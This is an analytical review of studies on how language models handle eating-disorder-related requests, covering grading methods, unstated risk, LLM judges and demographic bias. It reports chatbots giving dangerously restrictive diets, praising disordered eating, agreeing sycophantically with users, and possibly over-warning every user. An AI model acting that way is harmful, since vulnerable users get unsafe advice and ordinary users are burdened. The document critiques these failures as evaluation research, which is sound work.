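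A reply gets no credit for serving the user's stated aim of making readers eat less, because that isn't a legitimate purpose. But the user may also want a believable story about a teenager who is ill. The first two replies serve that purpose badly because they make the illness look wonderful, and the flat refusal doesn't serve it at all.

Adding up the marks ranks the partial refusal above the flat refusal, even though it includes the whole harmful diary, because its marks for expressing concern and giving a helpline offset the harm. A grader should therefore first rule out replies that contain harmful content, then compare the rest on the other marks. OpenAI's scoring for safe completions has much the same effect.

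A response that offers a safe creative alternative loses a mark for help because it doesn't ask how the user is, though a novelist might find that question annoying. A good grader would judge whether the offer suited the user, which is much harder than checking for a helpline number.

All the tests above try to measure harmful content, but they would not always catch pro-eating-disorder content. The clinician in Pucci and colleagues' study checked for guidance about food, so a diary that gave none but made starving look glamorous might have passed.

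Hardly any of these evaluations measure whether a redirection serves the user's purpose. Anthropic's benign refusal rate covers only harmless requests, which excludes this one. The flat refusal and the truthful diary would both pass on its harmless response rate. Pucci and colleagues' categories would probably count both as total refusals, since neither supplies what the user asked for. A developer who relied on these scores would have no reason to prefer the better reply.

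Evaluations pay a little more attention to tone. apgard checks whether replies acknowledge a young person's feelings, and KORA's top grade can take kindness into account if an LLM judge recognises it as a clinician would. Anthropic's specialists could also judge tone when they read Claude Opus 4.6's replies.

An offer of help is the easiest of the four to check badly. apgard checks whether replies point towards a trusted adult, and Anthropic's graders look for a crisis referral in long conversations about suicide. But a grader who checked only whether a reply mentioned a helpline would have passed Claude Opus 4.6 each time it recommended one that had closed.

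## Do models notice risk that the user does not state?

A model can take more care with someone who has an eating disorder only if something in the conversation suggests that they might have one. Many users with eating disorders never mention it, and their questions about food or fitness look ordinary.

Users may show unstated risk, meaning signs of vulnerability in the wording or pattern of their requests. Suppose someone asks for a lunch recipe, mentions that they are dreading a friend's birthday meal, and later asks why they are always cold. Each message is ordinary on its own, but together they would make a clinician curious. A healthy person could also send all three if their home were cold and they found the friend annoying.

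These conversations may already be fairly common. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* (Linardon, 2026) describes a survey in which about one in six community participants had used general-purpose language models for education or self-help.

### Ninety-seven questions from a forum

Researchers can test for unstated risk with questions that people with eating disorders have asked. Yim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for eating disorders*, had four models reply to 3,634 posts from eating disorder communities on Reddit. A clinical review found that some replies reinforced disordered behaviour and others missed emotional cues. Wang and colleagues point out that the study didn't examine which facts about the user made a reply better or worse.

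In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang and colleagues tested whether models notice unstated risk, using posts from an online forum that offers support to people with eating disorders, though they describe the community as pro-anorexia. They used a language model to pick out posts that asked for help or advice, drew 100 of these at random, and dropped the very short ones, which left 97. The posts often used the community's slang, and some gave the author's height, weight or gender.

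The researchers sent each question to three open models: Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Each model answered the question once without a user profile and once with each of 16 short profiles, written in the style of accounts in pro-eating-disorder communities. Every profile disclosed two of three attributes: race (White, Black or Asian), gender (male or female), and body mass index, or BMI, which is weight relative to height (low or high). About 70% of the profiles also indicated an eating disorder, for example by mentioning a relapse. Because the question stayed the same, the researchers could attribute consistent differences between the replies to the profile.

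Claude then acted as an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's replies against written criteria. It rated each reply as low, medium or high risk in each of Winecoff and Klyman's seven categories. A low rating earned two points, a medium rating one and a high rating none. The safety score is the total divided by 14, the maximum possible.

These invented replies show how the score behaves:

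| Reply | Low-risk ratings | Medium | High | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with one serious failure and one lesser one | 5 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 79% |
| Careful in most respects, with three serious failures | 4 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 57% |
| Bland throughout | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 50% |

A reply that encourages a dangerous diet might still score 79% because it avoids stereotypes, doesn't dwell on the body and so on. A reply with three serious failures scores higher than one that is merely generic. Gemma's average with a profile was 79.5%, and a developer can't tell from that figure alone whether the typical reply had one dangerous element or several slightly careless ones. The share of high-risk ratings, which Wang and colleagues report separately, is more useful.

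### What a disclosure changes

The models gave high-risk replies about twice as often when they saw only the question as when they also saw a profile. Adding a profile raised average scores by 6 to 8 points, and profiles that indicated an eating disorder raised them by 10 to 14.

If 70% of the profiles indicated an eating disorder and produced a gain of that size, they account for roughly all of the average improvement, though Wang and colleagues don't say this. The other 30% must have helped little, if at all, even though they imitated the same community's style and many listed a current BMI and a lower goal BMI. The models responded to a plain statement of the disorder but apparently made little use of these hints.

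The improvement also shows that these models can answer the same questions more safely. Scores rose even though Claude's criteria were stricter for users who had shown signs of vulnerability. Without a profile, the models' failures therefore seem to come more from not recognising the risk, or not acting on it, than from being unable to write a safer reply.

Model size explained little of the difference in scores. Gemma and Qwen are similar in size, but when given a profile, Gemma scored about 12 points higher. GLM is roughly 25 times as large as Gemma but scored only three points higher.

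The models did worst on general health advice and on avoiding encouragement of disordered behaviour, and best on not helping users hide symptoms. The good result on concealment may partly reflect the questions, because someone asking about a diet gives the model no particular opportunity to help hide symptoms.

After a disclosure, all three models scored lower in one category, narrow or stereotyped views of eating disorders, because they often became more cautious without challenging a misconception in the question. For example, if a user mentions having bulimia and adds that she can't really be ill at her size, a gentle reply that ignores the remark leaves the misconception uncorrected. The grading may also explain some of the decline, since the question of who gets eating disorders rarely comes up until someone mentions one.

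Flat refusals made up 0.04% of replies, which would be about two out of nearly 5,000. The models almost always answered questions about food, but they too readily answered as though the user were well.

### Recognising an illness when asked to

Models do much better when the task is to assess a case. Linardon and Messer (2026), in *Benchmarking Generative Artificial Intelligence Against Human Judgment in Eating Disorder Case Recognition*, gave ChatGPT-5.4 a written description of someone with a restrictive eating disorder and asked what the problem was. They varied the person's weight and repeated the test 20 times. They then compared the answers with those that human clinicians had given in earlier research:

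| Weight of the person described | ChatGPT identified a definite or possible eating disorder | Clinicians did | ChatGPT recommended specialist treatment | Clinicians did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 47% | 100% | 35% |
| Average | 100% | 21% | 100% | 19% |
| Higher | 90% | 16% | 100% | 17% |

Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 gave similar results. ChatGPT also recognised binge eating disorder in a second description every time, while 59% of members of the public did.

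The result is impressive, but the test had a major limitation because both descriptions were of people who were ill. A model that diagnosed an eating disorder in everyone would have scored at least as well. Repeating the test showed how consistently ChatGPT judged these two cases, but gave little evidence of how it would judge others.

Still, requests from users differ from the case descriptions in Wang and colleagues' study, which gather the relevant symptoms into a paragraph, leave out most of the rest of the person's life, and end by asking what is wrong. A person who asks for a meal plan is asking for help with a goal, and the model has to assess whether that goal is a symptom.

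Vague symptoms make even the assessment task harder. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten model configurations on 1,152 invented cases. When the description clearly met the criteria for anorexia, the models diagnosed it almost every time. When the researchers blurred the symptoms, the average rate of anorexia diagnosis fell to 24%. That drop isn't necessarily a failure, because the researchers had deliberately added details that pointed towards other diagnoses, such as depression. But it suggests that near-perfect results on textbook cases are weak evidence of how models handle ordinary conversations, which are less clear.

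### Can Claude grade the other models?

All the results in *Safer for Whom?* depend on Claude's grades. To check those grades, a clinician with expertise in eating disorders graded 90 of the replies by the same criteria, which produced 628 pairs of ratings to compare.

Wang and colleagues measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which accounts for the chance that two graders agree by luck. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. They used a version that counts a disagreement between low and high as four times as serious as one between neighbouring grades. The kappa was 0.77, which is conventionally considered substantial agreement and means that the weighted disagreement was 23% of what chance would have produced.

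Claude and the clinician gave the same rating in 74% of cases. Claude rated the risk lower than the clinician did in 18% and higher in 7%, so a developer relying on Claude's scores would think the models somewhat safer than the clinician did. If each disagreement was by a single grade, using the clinician's ratings would lower the average safety score by five or six percentage points.

The grades were also least reliable in two categories with striking results. Claude underrated the risk most often on concealment, in 25% of ratings, and the models seemed to do best in that category. Agreement was lowest on stereotypes, with a kappa of 0.54, and scores in that category fell after a disclosure. Both findings may be right, but they need a better check than the others.

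Claude saw the original post, but the clinician saw only the reply, even though the criteria depend on what the user has revealed. Some of their disagreement may therefore come from having different information. A second clinician would also have improved the comparison.

Claude wasn't grading its own replies, which removes one source of bias. But an LLM judge may share the weakness it is supposed to detect. If Claude misses a hint in a post, it won't mark another model down for missing it too. This would make replies look safer than they are, which is the direction of error the clinician found.

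LLM judges are probably good enough for comparing the same model under two conditions when the difference is large. I would not rely on them for small differences or for a claim that a model is safe enough to release. The clinician checked only replies to questions without profiles, so no human has verified the grades used to compare groups of users.

### Who gets the more careful answer

In those comparisons, Gemma and GLM scored about 15 percentage points higher when the profile gave a low BMI than when it gave a high one, and Qwen scored 25 percentage points higher. On the 14-point scale, 15 percentage points is about the same as one category going from low risk to high risk.

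The other gaps were generally under five points. Women got safer replies than men, and White users got safer replies than Black or Asian users. Replies to Black and Asian users did not differ significantly in safety. Wang and colleagues think the models may be relying on the stereotype that people with eating disorders are thin, White and female. Pucci and colleagues also found that safety varied with the user's stated gender.

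The stereotype may explain some of the BMI gap, but probably not all of it. The profiles gave a goal as well as a current BMI. In the low condition, someone already underweight wanted to lose more, which is close to openly declaring anorexia, while in the high condition, someone much larger wanted to lose weight, which many doctors would encourage. Even a model with no prejudice about body size would have a reason to treat the underweight person as at greater risk.

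But the larger person in this study deserved more caution than they got, because their question came from an eating disorder forum and most of the profiles indicated an illness. Some people who fit that description have atypical anorexia. A cleaner test would state the eating disorder in every profile and leave out the goal.

The grading criteria may explain some of the smaller gaps. In the stereotypes category, a reply loses points if it fails to recognise an eating disorder in someone who doesn't fit the stereotype. Replies to a thin White woman can't lose points this way. The category is worth up to 14 percentage points, so it could produce a gap of five points between otherwise equally good replies, but not Qwen's gap of 25.

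Two results from McCalla and colleagues further complicate the stereotype explanation, because neither fits the stereotype. They changed only the description of the patient and kept the wording of the symptoms identical. In the ambiguous cases, models were less likely to diagnose anorexia in women than in men, with an odds ratio of 0.43. At that ratio, a model that diagnosed anorexia in 30% of the men would diagnose it in about 16% of the women. The odds of an anorexia diagnosis were nearly three times as high for Asian patients as for White ones.

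The same study found that the odds of a depression diagnosis were about six times as high for Black patients as for White patients, and more than nine times as high for Latino and Latina patients. The researchers made the cases ambiguous on purpose, so depression may sometimes have been a reasonable answer, but it can't have been more reasonable for one patient than for another with identical symptoms.

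The findings on gender don't strictly contradict each other, because the studies used different models and diagnosing a patient is a different task from answering a diet question. But they make it risky to assume that bias always favours the same people. A developer who made a model more suspicious of eating disorders in men might correct one error and worsen another.

In Linardon and Messer's test, ChatGPT was only slightly affected by the person's weight when identifying an eating disorder, missing it in two of 20 replies about the larger person. Weight made a much bigger difference to the human clinicians in the comparison. A model may therefore recognise an eating disorder in a larger person when asked to look for it, but still give the same person a diet on request.

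### Clues spread over a conversation

Wang and colleagues tested only single messages. They had tried longer conversations, but the simulated user's replies drifted away from the original question. mPACT, a benchmark from the Seattle company mpathic, avoids that problem by having licensed clinicians create the conversations. Trained clinicians also grade whether the model detects the risk, interprets it correctly and responds well, according to mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026). They mark helpful and harmful behaviour separately, so one reply can show both.

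The eating disorder part of mPACT includes conversations with people who have milder symptoms as well as people who are openly and severely ill. Some of the signs of illness look like ordinary dieting, discipline or fitness, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*. mpathic tested six major models on this part and another about suicide.

Eating disorders were the weakest area for every model. GeekWire reports that scores clustered around a neutral baseline, whereas the models did considerably better on suicide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best overall on eating disorders and had the lowest rate of harmful behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in high-risk scenarios but struggled with subtler signs. GPT-5.2 was strong on supportive behaviour but was also the most likely to give harmful or risky information. All three models now have successors.

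GPT-5.2's "neutral" result needs careful interpretation. A score near the middle might mean that a model did nothing very good or very bad, or that it was about equally warm and dangerous. In one conversation that GeekWire describes, a user mentioned a sign of disordered eating in passing, and the model praised it and asked a friendly follow-up question, which may well have sounded supportive.

mPACT also gives more weight to higher-risk scenarios. That is sensible if the aim is to prevent deaths, but it may flatter a model that handles obvious danger well and misses the early signs. For unstated risk, a separate score for the subtle conversations would be more informative than the total.

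mpathic co-founder Danielle Schlosser told Axios that advice also tends to get worse as conversations go on. She puts some of the trouble down to models' tendency to agree with users. Extra messages could give a model more evidence that somebody is ill, but they also give it more chances to go along with them.

mpathic sells its services to leading AI laboratories, including some whose models it may have tested. It says that it applies the same standards to everyone. The company has a commercial reason to find problems that laboratories will pay to fix, and another to avoid embarrassing its clients, and it is hard to say which would matter more. It offers the underlying data only to those it considers qualified. None of this makes the results wrong, but they would be more convincing if researchers with no stake in them had repeated the test.

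### Chatbots that don't ask

A clinician who was unsure about a teenager's diet question would probably ask why they wanted to know. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* (Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots answered without asking. The researchers wrote scripts for ten fictional children aged 10 or 15, and people with experience of eating disorders helped refine them. Some of the children were curious about weight or dieting, some were upset about their bodies, and two showed signs of an eating disorder. The researchers ran each script once through ChatGPT and once through Claude in the winter of 2023–24.

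Both chatbots gave friendly, formulaic replies that tended to list instructions about food, sleep and exercise and then suggest talking to an adult. They turned questions about weight into questions about health, but much of the advice was still about managing weight, and some of it encouraged restriction. When children asked about dieting, a chatbot sometimes listed commercial diets even though it already had their age.

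The replies depended on how the question was worded. Children who asked about their appearance got replies about how bodies differ and why they shouldn't compare themselves with others, while children who asked about weight or eating got advice framed around weight. The same worry may lie behind both kinds of question, and a child can't know which wording will get the kinder reply.

The two children with a possible eating disorder wanted to lose weight quickly and secretly, although health professionals had told them they were underweight. These were clear warning signs. The chatbots sensibly encouraged them to talk honestly with their parents, but they also gave general guidance on food, and ChatGPT told one of them about the benefits of regular exercise. Neither chatbot directed any of the children to a regulated service such as the UK's National Health Service.

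Those chatbots are very old, and 20 conversations are too few to establish how often anything happens. The pattern has lasted, however. Medvedeva, Boyko and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and mental health*, gave five chatbots a request from someone who believed they were fat and urgently wanted a severe diet. All five warned about rapid weight loss and recommended a nutritionist, but they also supplied a dangerously restrictive plan. Only one suggested a psychologist. Medvedeva and colleagues also criticize the chatbots for not telling the user that their weight was normal, but the abstract doesn't mention the user's height, which is needed to judge that.

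Wang and colleagues, mpathic, and Sheen and colleagues used different models, kinds of conversation and graders, but all three found that models tended to give conventional health advice to people for whom it was a bad idea. I find that agreement more persuasive than any of the individual scores. The findings are not entirely independent, since Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft is an author of *Safer for Whom?*, endorsed mPACT in mpathic's announcement, and was one of the experts Winecoff and Klyman interviewed. But Sheen and colleagues reached much the same conclusion separately, and several years of model development separate their test from the others.

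### Suspecting everyone

A model could most easily do well on these tests by treating every diet question as a sign of illness. Wang and colleagues try to guard against this by instructing the judge not to assume that a user has an eating disorder unless something suggests it. For a user who shows no such signs, they rate general population figures as medium risk instead of high. Yet to get the top rating for health advice, a reply must warn that general guidance may not apply to the person and can be harmful. A model trained to maximise that score might add the warning to every answer about food.

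This would annoy people. A runner who asks about breakfast and gets a question about their relationship with food may also conclude that it is strange to care about eating before a run. When a warning appears every time, people learn to skip it, including those who need it.

Sheen and colleagues suggest that chatbots should ask for more context and adjust their replies as they learn more. For example, if a chatbot learned that a child wanted to lose weight secretly, it would stop giving diet advice and direct the child to support. They also warn that simply refusing questions about eating and bodies might drive teenagers to eating disorder forums.

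Asking works best when the question is useful to everybody. "What are you hoping this will help with?" would improve the advice for the runner and give somebody who is ill a chance to mention more than the recipe, without requiring the model to decide that either of them has a disorder. Some people will give a misleading answer, and research that Sheen and colleagues cite suggests that people may tell a chatbot less than they would tell a human counsellor. When the reply is misleading or incomplete, the model has to give an answer that would be reasonably safe for either reader.

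When several clues accumulate, the model should become more direct and say what it has noticed. It could ask, "You've mentioned being cold and dreading that meal, and I wondered how things are going with food." A user who is fine can easily say so. A diagnosis would be presumptuous and could reveal something the person hasn't told anyone, for instance if they share an account. Wang and colleagues ask that nobody use their findings to profile users or infer a diagnosis from demographic characteristics.

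None of these studies measured how often models suspect an eating disorder without good reason. All of Wang and colleagues' questions came from an eating disorder forum, and both people in Linardon and Messer's cases were ill. Four of Sheen and colleagues' children were only curious, but the researchers weren't looking for excessive caution. A better test would add questions on the same subjects from a general fitness forum and count how often the model raises the possibility of an eating disorder in each set. If it does so equally often in both, it isn't recognising risk.
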